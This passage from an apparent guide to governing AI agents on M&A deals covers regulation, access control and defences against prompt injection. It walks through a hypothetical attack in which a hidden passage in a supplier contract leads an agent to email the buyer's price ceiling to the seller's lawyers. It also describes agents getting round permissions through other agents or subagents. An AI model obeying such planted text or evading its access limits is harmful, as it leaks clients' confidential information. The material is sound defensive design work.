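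A deal can still involve one of the Act's high-risk uses. If the buyer asked the agent to rank the manufacturer's managers and decide whom to dismiss after the sale, that would come under the employment entry. A firm that adapts a general-purpose agent for such a use can also become its "provider" under the Act and take on a developer's duties.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risk, context and autonomy. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. Under Article 26, the firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

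EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One duty that already applies can affect an ordinary deal. Article 50 requires the provider of a system meant to interact directly with people to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That duty could cover an agent that negotiates with the seller's lawyers by email, but an agent that only drafts for the associate would not need a notice to those lawyers.

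European financial regulators mostly rely on existing rules. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that investment firms using AI for retail clients remain bound by their usual duties, and that their management bodies are responsible. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has said it does not plan AI-specific rules, and points to its current principles and to the regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas. The UK Competition and Markets Authority issued guidance on agents in March 2026, but it is for businesses whose agents deal with consumers.

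The EU's Market Abuse Regulation affects the invented deal more directly than the AI Act does. The buyer is a listed company, so its plan to spend 180 million euros may well be inside information. Disclosing it improperly is unlawful whether a banker or a program sends the email. Advisers must also list everyone with access to inside information, which probably includes anyone who can read the agent's notes or logs. The agent itself does not belong on the list because it is not a person.

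US banks have no current guidance from supervisors on validating an AI agent. For 15 years, they applied the supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk, which called for independent validation and continued monitoring of the models they used. In April 2026, supervisors replaced it with guidance that expressly excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks still have general duties to operate safely and to manage their vendors.

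In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents, one of the few from any government. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and prepare users for their role. It also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. As a starting point for a firm's own policy, it is more useful than the US bank guidance.

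### When an agent's message can bind the firm

Contract law has dealt with automated messages for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program used to start an action or respond to messages without review by an individual. That definition covers the deal team's agent. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and a program can also form a contract with a person. A firm therefore cannot escape a contract just by showing that nobody read the message.

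Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic record, such as a message, to a person if the record was that person's act, and the official commentary extends this to the acts of the person's electronic agent. Section 14 does not address attribution. The Act applies only where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer agreement from how they behaved.

Another test from the law of agency is apparent authority. A representative can bind a principal without actual permission if the other side reasonably believes the representative has it because of something the principal said or did. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an agent in this legal sense. In the invented deal, the buyer is the principal and the advisory firm is its representative, so the seller's belief must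 be about the firm's authority.

In an early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot said that travellers could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page, which the chatbot linked to, said that the discount could not be claimed after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its site, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

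The decision does not bind other courts, and it rests on negligent misrepresentation rather than contract. It also involved a consumer, whereas a seller with its own bankers and lawyers would find it harder to argue that it reasonably relied on a strange message. Even so, other courts are also likely to reject the argument that the software was responsible for itself.

### An offer sent in error

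Suppose the buyer's board authorises a bid of 171 million euros after the fall in earnings. The agent uses the previous day's draft and sends the seller an offer of 180 million from the firm's email account. The seller accepts within the hour.

Whether the letter binds the buyer depends largely on what kind of letter it was. Under the terms of a sale process, nobody is usually bound until both sides sign a final agreement, and early bids are normally marked non-binding. The buyer could then withdraw the figure, though the seller would know that it had considered paying 180 million. Some auctions ask for binding offers in the last round, with a signed agreement attached, and the seller could form a contract by accepting one, though local formalities may prevent this. In Germany, for example, selling shares in a private limited company requires a notary.

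If the letter was a binding offer, the seller must show that the buyer is responsible for it. That would be fairly easy if the sale instructions told bidders to submit through their advisers and the buyer had sent its earlier bids from the same account. If the buyer had never authorized the firm to make offers, it could deny the firm's authority, and the seller might then sue the firm for claiming authority it lacked.

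The buyer might also plead mistake. US courts rarely release a party from its own error unless the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An offer of 180 million is only about 5 per cent above the authorised bid and matches the earlier valuation, so the seller had no reason to suspect an error. With an offer of 1.8 billion, the seller would have had reason to know. The Electronic Transactions Act's section on errors helps an individual who makes an error while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, but it doesn't help a firm whose own agent made the error.

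The law of mistake is even harder to apply when both sides use software. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs on a Singapore currency exchange made trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled them. The Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known when writing the program. The majority found no knowledge of a mistake and held that the exchange had no right to cancel. That approach suits a program with fixed rules, but it would be difficult to use for a language model, whose developers cannot foresee the particular offers it will accept.

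If the contract stands, the buyer pays 9 million more than its board approved and will try to recover the difference from the firm. The firm can easily reduce this risk by asking the buyer to tell the seller in writing, at the start of the process, that only a letter signed by a named director counts as an offer. The seller would then struggle to claim that it relied on an email from the adviser.

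### Whether the existing rules are enough

FINRA and the bar associations largely hold that existing rules are adequate. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, a 2026 opinion that also covers agents, concludes that AI creates no new ethical duties and that existing ones apply in a new setting. The Workplace Privacy Report, a law blog, describes this as a growing national consensus. Rules that apply to any technology do not go out of date quickly, and firms cannot use the lack of a law on their particular tool as an excuse. *Moffatt* supports this view, since the tribunal needed only the ordinary law of negligence.

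Critics say that the rules assume a human pace of work. An article in the National Law Review argues that policies designed to catch false statements cannot govern a system that takes a dozen consequential actions between checks. Ruppert concedes part of this for FINRA, writing that agents may lack "the transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the financial regulators for waiting to see what happened. The committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain how much assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI.

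The two sides are partly answering different questions. Existing law clearly holds the firm and its professionals responsible for an agent's acts, but it is much less clear about how much supervision is enough. Courts and regulators have spent decades working out what counts as reasonable supervision of a banker, and they have hardly begun to do so for agents. Saurack reports that a KPMG survey in June 2026 found 51 per cent of banks piloting agents, while FINRA had not started any formal rulemaking on AI. Firms therefore have to guess at the standard, and may learn it only after something has gone wrong.

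Another remedy, besides new legislation, is to explain how existing duties apply to agents. California's bar did this for agents that can send client information. FINRA could do the same for deal correspondence, and in Notice 24-09 it already invites firms to ask how a rule applies to a particular use. Detailed rules are risky, however, because a regulator could require approval of every action before anyone knows whether people can review that many actions well.

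### Duties and the evidence for them

| Duty | Who owes it | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise transactions and correspondence (Rule 3110, binding) | The broker-dealer, through a registered principal | Written procedures; for each review of a message, the reviewer, message, date and any action taken |
| Keep communications with investors fair and balanced (Rule 2210, binding) | The broker-dealer | The final text and the sources behind its claims |
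| Retain business communications (Rule 17a-4, binding) | The broker-dealer | Messages and approvals for at least three years; prompts and tool calls as a precaution |
| Limit, log and be able to stop agents (FINRA's oversight reports, suggested) | No separate duty, but relevant to reasonable supervision | A list of the agent's permissions, its activity log and the name of the person who can shut it down |
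| Competence (state conduct rules, binding) | Each lawyer who uses the agent | Training and test records; signs of real review, such as corrections |
| Client confidentiality (state conduct rules, binding) | Each lawyer | Access settings for each matter, human review before anything leaves the firm, and client consent where needed |
| Supervision (state conduct rules, binding) | Managing and supervising lawyers | An AI policy, staff training and checks on vendors |
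| Human oversight (EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, high-risk uses only) | The provider for design; the firm using the system for staffing | A note on whether each use is high-risk; if so, named and trained overseers |
| Protect inside information (EU Market Abuse Regulation, binding) | Everyone who holds it, including advisers | A list of the people with access, including those who can read the agent's notes and logs |
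| Stay within the client's authority (agency law and the engagement contract, binding) | The adviser | The client's written approval of the price and terms; notice to the seller of who can sign an offer |

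## Deciding which files and systems the agent may use

An agent can leak, overwrite or send only what its access settings let it reach, so restricting access limits the damage from later mistakes, including ones nobody predicted. The guiding principle, least privilege, is to give a person or program only the access the current task needs. For a deal, the firm lists the systems the agent could reach, chooses the identity it will act under, grants access for that deal alone, decides when that access ends, and tests that the agent cannot reach anything else.

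Research on how to decide which files and systems an agent may use is still new. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and finds many proposals but few documented systems in which a firm can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let someone contest it afterwards.

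### Listing the systems

One connector can give an agent access to several systems. Anthropic says firms usually start with its Microsoft 365 connector, which covers Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive. A team that turns it on to let the agent read the deal mailbox may also give it access to years of chats and shared folders. The list of what the agent may use should therefore name individual mailboxes, folders and sections of the data room, with an owner for each.

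The firm's list of agents should also cover those that nobody registered. Surapani and colleagues use the term "shadow agents" for scripts and assistants that run on somebody's login or a shared key, outside the firm's inventory. If one of them opens a confidential file, the log may show only the key. Heavy approval procedures tend to drive people towards such workarounds, so the researchers recommend making registration easier than avoiding it. Anthropic advises administrators to install plugins centrally instead of leaving it to each employee, which also helps keep the list complete.

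### Three identities the agent can act under

The simplest choice is to let the agent sign in with the associate's username and password. The agent then has exactly the same access as the associate, including to old deals and personal correspondence. The log also attributes the agent's actions to the associate, so if the agent downloads 400 files at three in the morning, the associate appears to have done it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on permissions for agents, argues that agents should have their own identities rather than impersonate users. The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, in comments to the US standards agency NIST posted on the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's website, asked for ways to let an agent act for a person without exposing that person's main login.

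A shared service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Microsoft lists automation and backup as typical uses for access without a signed-in user. A shared account is convenient for an agent that serves many teams, but it needs enough access for all of them, so one mistake can affect every deal. The log would show the account but not the banker who gave the instruction. Such a log is poorly suited to the supervision rules for broker-dealers, which require records of who prepared each outgoing message.

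The third choice is a separate agent identity that acts for a named user, such as an associate. Each log entry can then include both the agent's name and the associate's. A mistake by the agent can affect only files and systems that both are allowed to use, and the firm can suspend the agent without cutting off the associate's access. This takes more work to set up, but it is the best of the three for deal work.

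A separate identity does not guarantee these benefits. Microsoft offers identities for agents and blocks some high-risk permissions for them, but an agent can use such an identity either on a user's behalf or with its own privileges. An agent using its own privileges has much the same weakness as a service account. Firms are most likely to face this problem with overnight work, when nobody is signed in. Giving each agent a human manager, as BNY does, establishes who is generally responsible for it, but the log should still show who requested each run.

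Official guidance on these choices is still being prepared. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible NIST project to distinguish agents from people in access systems and link each agent to specific users. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), has a summary of public comments but no finished guide.

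### The overlap rule

An agent should be able to open a file only if the user may see it, the agent may see it and the deal permits its use. If U, A and D are the sets of files that pass each test, the agent's effective access E is their overlap:

E = U ∩ A ∩ D

Much business software already applies the first two tests. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* explains that an application acting for a user can do only what both the user and the application are permitted to do. In its example, an application has permission to read every file in an organisation, but when it acts for a user, it can read only the files that user could already open.

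The old refinancing papers show why a deal needs the third test. When that job ended, someone gave the whole department access to its folder, so the associate's login can open the memo about the customer that was likely to leave. The agent can open it too, because its identity has access to the department's archive. The memo would pass both of Microsoft's tests, yet the firm may not use the manufacturer's secrets to help a buyer.

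The agent also may not use the file of customer prices when it works for the associate. The buyer competes with the manufacturer, so the seller shows these prices only to a "clean team", a small group that keeps them away from the buyer's sales staff. The agent works for some members of the clean team, but the associate isn't one of them.

| File | Associate may see it | Agent may see it | Deal permits it | Result of the associate's search |
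|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreements that the firm has cleared as precedents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Returned |
| Refinancing memo | Yes | Yes | No | Left out |
| Customer prices for the clean team | No | Yes | Yes | Left out |
| The associate's own performance review | Yes | No | No | Left out |

The deal's list should name the files and systems the agent may use. A list of forbidden files would have left out the refinancing memo, because nobody on the team knew it existed. With a list of permitted files, the agent may not use an unknown or unlabelled document until someone with authority over conflicts and confidentiality approves it. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes miss a useful precedent because no one has labelled it.

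Firms may have to build this third test themselves. Surapani and colleagues found that the standard access controls from Amazon, Google and Microsoft can restrict which systems an agent calls, but do not record which task justifies the call. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, a research system that comes closer. CapScope uses trusted input to limit the authority available for the whole task, stores each agent's permissions outside the model's context, and checks every tool call against them.

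Researchers struggle to work out limits on what an agent may do from an ordinary request, since "summarize and send the report" doesn't specify which data the agent needs or who should receive the result. This is easier in deal work because law firms and banks already give each job a number and record who works on it. The limits can come from that record rather than from the wording of a prompt.

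### Filtering before text reaches the model

The filter has to remove the memo before any of its text enters the model's input. If the search returns everything, an instruction to ignore restricted passages cannot guarantee that the model will do so. A check of the finished draft would have to recognise the memo's content in new words. For example, "Demand from a key account may soften" shares no name or figure with the memo but reveals the same fact to the buyer. By the time of that check, copies of the passage may also be in the log, the agent's notes and any file that a subagent has saved.

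The permission check should also run before the search ranks its results. If the search ranks the whole archive, takes the top ten passages and then drops eight restricted ones, the associate gets only two, even if many permitted passages ranked eleventh or lower. A notice that the search had hidden eight results would make things worse, because it would reveal that the firm holds restricted papers on the manufacturer.

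Out-of-date permissions are another danger. A search index often stores a copy of each file's access list. If the compliance team closes a folder on Tuesday and the index doesn't update until Sunday, the search can keep returning the folder's contents for five days. The harness can prevent this by checking the source system's current permissions before it gives the agent a passage.

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put such checks. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one close to the file is harder to bypass but often has only the account name to work with. Using both makes sense here because the document system can test whether the associate and the agent may open a file, and the harness can test whether the file belongs to the deal.

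### Separate rights to read, write and send

Microsoft advises developers that an application with the right to read something shouldn't automatically have the right to update it. Permission to send carries a further risk, because it can let information leave the firm permanently. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can both read the data room and send email, for example, could send confidential files to a stranger.

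On the invented deal, the firm might grant these rights:

| System | Read | Write | Send or upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data room | Folders open to the user | No | No |
| Archive | Cleared precedents | No | No |
| Valuation spreadsheet | Yes | A working copy only | No |
| Deal mailbox | Yes | Drafts | No; a person approves and sends |

With these settings, the agent could still have corrected the earnings figure and drafted the note to the buyer, but it could not have found the memo or sent the email.

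Software permissions are often too broad for this. OAuth, the common standard for giving an application limited access to an account, can grant permission to send email, but Surapani and colleagues point out that such a permission does not normally specify the recipient, the content or the task. They recommend applying least privilege at several levels: which tools the agent has, whether the current step needs one, what details a tool call may contain, how much data comes back, and what a subagent inherits. For the mailbox, the firm could provide a tool that saves drafts but none that sends them, limit searches to messages about this deal, return attachments only on request, and give the subagent that checks the schedules no mailbox access.

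Write access needs care too, because an agent can leak a document by saving it in the wrong folder. A useful rule is that everyone who can read a new file must also be allowed to read every source used to make it. The agent could then save a summary of the clean team's price data in the clean team's folder but not in the general deal folder. Computer scientists call this information-flow control. It is harder to apply than a simple permission, because the harness has to track which sources went into each file.

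### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone uses, knowingly or not, to reach resources that the program can access but they cannot. The problem is much older than language models. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it for agents using a set R of permitted (party, resource) pairs. The agent is a confused deputy when it opens a resource for which (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an agent has access to the personnel database for administrative work, and an employee who isn't allowed to see the database asks it to show everyone's salary. The agent uses its own permissions when it should apply the employee's.

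The same failure could happen with the clean team's files on the invented deal. Suppose the agent runs under a shared service account that can open the whole data room. The associate asks what the manufacturer's ten largest customers pay, perhaps without knowing that the prices are restricted. The agent opens the file and answers. The data room's log shows an account opening a file it was allowed to open, so nothing looks wrong. Hostile text in a document can also steer an agent into using this kind of access for an outsider.

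The overlap rule prevents this because the price file is not in U, the set of files the associate may see. The associate's login can open the refinancing memo, however, so even an agent that correctly applied the associate's permissions would retrieve it.

Using several agents together creates more ways around limits on access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it to act on its behalf. Language models are especially prone to comply because developers do not generally train them to question whether the person or program giving an instruction has the authority to give it. An agent that can create subagents might also launch one with the permission it lacks.

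Each request between agents should carry the original user's identity and no more authority than the subtask needs. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which analyses security gaps in multi-agent systems, requires every step to trace back to a person's grant of authority. One method uses macaroons, digital tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. The main agent could add "read only" and "this schedule only" to its own token and pass the result to a subagent. The file system must be able to interpret and enforce those restrictions. Surapani and colleagues note that systems applying this idea to agents are still early proposals.

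### Ending access

A fixed expiry date is a useful safeguard, but a key can remain valid after the work is done or expire in the middle of it. Surapani and colleagues suggest also considering the state of the task, the time of the last check and the number of times the agent has used its permission. On the invented deal, the firm could grant access for 30 days at a time and issue keys that last an hour, issuing no new keys once the grant ends. The grant should end early if the buyer withdraws from the auction or the associate leaves the team.

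Decisions about access must also apply to agents that are already running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a check at the start of a long task is not enough, and that subagents may keep running after someone stops the agent that created them. If the harness checks access at every tool call, a subagent whose access has been revoked is blocked at its next call.

Shared agents make access harder to manage. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that keeps a shared agent available while at least one independent grant of access to it remains. This helps when one of two partners who authorised an agent goes on leave. When the deal ends, however, the firm has to withdraw every grant, or the agent will stay available.

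New tools can widen an agent's access without anyone changing its permissions. For example, a data-room provider might add an upload function to a connector that the firm approved only for reading. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, advises companies to reassess their controls when they update the model, connect a tool, change a prompt or broaden the agent's mandate (Daly, 2026, *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*). He would scale each reassessment to the risk.

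After access ends, the firm should disable the agent's identity but keep its record, so that a supervisor can still investigate what the agent did. The firm should decide separately what to do with the agent's notes and any copies in the search index, since these remain after its access key is withdrawn. Confidentiality agreements commonly require bidders to return or destroy the seller's documents.

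### Testing that refusals work

A tester can plant an invented fact in a restricted file and look for it in the agent's work. The fact should be impossible to guess. For example, the file might say that a made-up customer called Halden Tools accounts for 37 per cent of the manufacturer's sales and plans to leave in March. The tester then runs the agent on behalf of an associate with normal access and tries each way the fact might leak.

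- **Search results.** The tester searches for the manufacturer and for Halden Tools, then reads the raw results in the log. The final answer is not enough, because the model may have received the passage and simply not used it.
- **Summaries.** An earlier summary may contain the fact without the restrictions of the original file. The tester asks for an overview of the manufacturer's customers. A person should read the answer, since a word search would miss "one buyer takes over a third of output".
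- **Memory.** The tester lets the agent read the fact on one test deal, closes that deal and opens another. Asking about Halden Tools on the second deal is a start, but the better test is to inspect the notes that the harness loads, because the model might not mention everything it has been given.
- **Over-shared folders.** The tester lists every file that the agent can open for a junior user and compares it with the deal's list. Any extra file is a fault, even if no search has yet returned it. People may go years without finding a badly shared folder, while an agent can find it with one query.

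A software filter should give the same result each time under the same conditions, so one failed test is enough to show a fault. When the outcome depends on the model's choices, one passed test is weak evidence, so the tester should repeat it with different wording. The tests should also include files that the agent ought to open, because a system that refuses everything is secure but useless. Surapani and colleagues recommend reporting wrongful refusals and delays alongside the attacks prevented.

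Some leaks involve only unrestricted files. An agent that can read the firm's calendars and staffing lists might notice that three colleagues have blocked out the same afternoons, that all of them specialise in the manufacturer's industry, and that one is travelling to the manufacturer's home town. From this it could infer that another team is advising a rival bidder. That inference breaches the information barrier, even though everyone in the firm can see each entry. Surapani and colleagues found no settled solution to this problem, and NIST requests advice on it in its concept paper. The most practical remedy is to leave firm-wide calendars and staffing lists out of the files and systems the agent may use for the deal.

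### The banks' restrictions on outside agents

In October 2026, several large US banks restricted or blocked third-party AI agents that customers used to try to access their accounts. The restrictions show what happens when an organisation cannot tell an agent from the person whose login it uses. They did not apply to the banks' own agents, and they are little evidence of how well agents perform on deals.

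*Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking AI agents that customers use to access their accounts, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already set out the bank's position on 13 October, according to *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026). Customers had typically given an agent their username and password, which most banks' terms forbid. Bank staff then struggled to tell whether a person or an agent was using the account, and whether the customer had asked for what the agent was doing. Executives were especially worried about agents that could buy things or move money.

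The evidence that agents acted against their users' wishes is weaker. Mills relied on unnamed sources for reports of agents that appeared to act independently of instructions, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. In Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), the head of the brokerage Charles Schwab says the firm does not have to block many agents. An industry source in the same report says a bank cannot call a transaction unauthorised if the customer shared the login. The banks' difficulty in identifying agents is reason enough for caution, even if none went rogue.

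Mills found that most of the banks had given agents read-only access or were moving towards it, as they already do for budgeting apps. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes the same distinction between letting an agent see an account and letting it move money on its own. A deal team makes a similar distinction when it lets an agent read the data room but not upload a bid.

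One proposed solution is a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that the receiving organisation can check. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in. He told Daly that banks are right to limit agents until such credentials exist. The credential he proposes would show that a verified person had authorised the agent to do particular things within set limits. FIDO is working with other standards bodies on the identity system this would need.

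Such a system is some way off. Digital identity schemes differ between countries and, in the United States, between states. Surapani and colleagues say organisations have yet to agree on who may issue credentials for agents, how quickly others would learn that a credential had been withdrawn, and how to translate one organisation's limits into another's permissions. NIST's concept paper does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later work may.

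The firm in the invented deal faces the same problem from the other side, because its agent is an outsider in the seller's data room. If the agent uses the associate's login, the seller cannot tell whether the agent or the associate opened a document. The firm should ask the seller whether the data room's terms allow agents and, if they do, request a separate read-only login in the agent's name.

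## Guarding against instructions hidden in deal documents

Prompt injection is text in a document or message that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. An attacker can plant it without a login to the firm's systems. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of defences, describes an attacker who needs little more than a way to put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email.

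### Why deal work is exposed

Much of what an agent reads on a deal comes from people whose interests differ from the client's. The agent also has access to the client's confidential papers, and if it can send email, instructions hidden in someone else's document can make it send those papers to outsiders.

Hidden instructions in a data room could come from someone other than the seller. The room contains contracts and reports from suppliers, customers and former advisers, which the seller may never have read closely. A seller who planted instructions would also risk a fraud claim and the loss of the sale, so an outsider or an employee acting alone may be more likely to have planted them.

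On the invented deal, suppose the buyer plans to bid 171 million euros and its board has set a price ceiling of 178 million, in a paper that the deal team may read. One supplier contract in the data room carries a passage, easy for a person to overlook, that asks for the buyer's price ceiling. The firm has let the agent send email. The associate asks it to find any supplier contract that the supplier could end after a sale, and to email questions about those contracts to the seller's lawyers. Without further defences, the run might go like this:

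1. The agent opens the supplier contracts, and the hidden passage enters the model's input.
2. The model treats the passage as part of the task and issues a tool call to open the board paper.
3. The harness checks the access rights. The associate, the agent and the deal all pass, so the file opens.
4. The model writes its questions, includes the ceiling and emails everything to the seller's lawyers.

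Access rights could not prevent this, because the agent opened only files it was allowed to open. The seller now knows it can hold out for another 7 million.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

An agent's conversation is a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software joins these messages into a single string before every call to the model. The labels remain in the string as markers, but the model computes its next words from all of the text at once. Training makes the model more likely to follow the user than an instruction in a contract, but doesn't guarantee it. Engineers largely fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no separate channel for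 commands.

Better markers would not solve the problem, because legitimate deal documents are full of instructions. A seller's process letter tells bidders what to submit, to whom and by when, and a useful agent should take those instructions into account. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions. That user has unintentionally authorised any instructions an attacker put in the file.

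The more dependable defences therefore assume that hidden text will sometimes fool the model, and limit what can happen next.

### Keeping reading apart from sending

A firm can start by preventing the agent that reads the data room from sending messages or accessing the buyer's own papers. A person or a second agent handles the correspondence. In the supplier case, the attack then fails at step 3, because the harness blocks access to the board paper however persuasive the hidden passage is.

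The weak point is the handover, because a written summary from the reading agent can carry the hidden request to the second agent. Costa and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which the software stores untrusted text in a variable (a named container) and shows the main model only the name. The main model can forward the contents without having them in its input. If it needs a summary, it can call a quarantined model (a separate model with no tools), and the software stores the answer in another variable.

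They tested the strictest form, in which nothing looks inside the variables, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments and 36 attack goals. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defences, and none succeeded against the strict version. But the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments, fell from 84 to 47 per cent.

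Separation also does not ensure that a summary is accurate. Costa and colleagues note that an email could get the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A passage in the supplier contract could also make it omit the supplier's right to walk away, which might cost the buyer more than a leaked ceiling, so a person still has to read the important contracts.

### Limiting where messages can go

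The harness can also restrict the agent to a list of approved recipients. This reliably keeps information from reaching an unknown address, provided the list covers every route out, including uploads, web requests and calendar invitations. The agent should still complete nearly as many tasks on a deal, since the firm knows the other side's advisers from the start. Costa and colleagues did not measure the effect of a recipient list on its own.

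The recipient list would not stop the attack in the supplier case, because the seller's lawyers are on it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes more generally that if email is allowed at all, an injected instruction can make the agent send secrets in a plausible message. Recipient lists work best against strangers, but in a deal the party with the most to gain from a leak is usually an approved recipient. A stricter list would let the agent write only to the buyer and the deal team, so a person would have to forward anything meant for the seller. That would stop the attack at step 4 if the person noticed the figure.

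### Fixing the plan before reading

The model can write its whole plan from the associate's request before it opens any outside document, and the harness can then run only the steps in that plan. CaMeL, a design from 2025, works this way. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains that one model turns the trusted request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Separate software runs the program, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text.

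For the associate's request, the plan would be to open the supplier contracts, extract the termination clauses, write the questions and email them. No step opens the board paper, so the attack stops at step 2. Hidden text cannot add a step to a finished plan, but it can change the data that a step uses. If the associate had asked for an email that drew on both the contracts and the board paper, the plan would have opened the paper legitimately, and the ceiling could have ended up in the email.

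A fixed plan works poorly for tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds. In AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues classed 5 per cent of office tasks, 10 per cent of travel tasks and about 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks as being of this kind. Deal work probably includes many such tasks. A fixed plan would have prevented the archive search that turned up the old refinancing memo, but it would also have left the fall in earnings unexplained.

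A looser method is to have the model start by discarding every tool it does not expect to need. In the same tests, this cut successful attacks from 152 to 20.

The wording of the request also matters. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user didn't name an action and left the agent to do whatever the content called for. "Send these five questions to the seller's lawyers" is therefore safer than "deal with whatever the seller's lawyers need".

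### Labelling data by origin

The harness can use information-flow control to govern what the agent sends, as well as where it saves files. Microsoft's FIDES system (Costa et al.) gives each piece of data one label for whether it came from a trusted source and another for who may read it.

Let S(x) be the set of people who may read x. Anything the agent makes from x and y gets the overlap as its label:

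S(x) ∩ S(y)

A message may go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader. The deal team and the buyer may read the board paper. The deal team, the buyer and the seller's lawyers may read the supplier contract. An email that draws on both may go only to the deal team and the buyer, so the harness blocks it at step 4. The harness would block it even if the model had written "a little under 180" instead of the exact figure, because the label depends on the model's input, not its output.

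Under a second rule, which relies on the trust label, the agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. In an ordinary agent, this rule would block all such actions once a data-room document entered the input, because every later decision would count as untrusted. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text in variables. The main model can then decide to send an email based only on trusted text, even if the body of the email comes from an untrusted document. If the decision depends on the document's contents, the quarantined model can return a yes or no. A question such as "Can this supplier leave after a sale?" needs only a one-word answer, which is too short to carry a new instruction. The tests did not include this yes-or-no feature.

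Costa and colleagues measured these results with GPT-4o:

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, but even FIDES completed only about half of the tasks on average. Part of that loss came from the model's trouble with variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose fewer tasks. Other failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule forbids. A seller's process letter would cause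 the same problem, which the associate could solve by reading the letter and typing the steps into the request.

CaMeL also records the source and permitted readers of every value and checks them before each tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *ToolFence* (2026) later found it significantly slower than simple filters, partly because it has to generate long programs. The delay matters little in an overnight review but could be a nuisance to an associate waiting for an answer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the use of Python, because some of the language's features make programs hard to check before they run. *CaMeLoT* addresses this with temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events.

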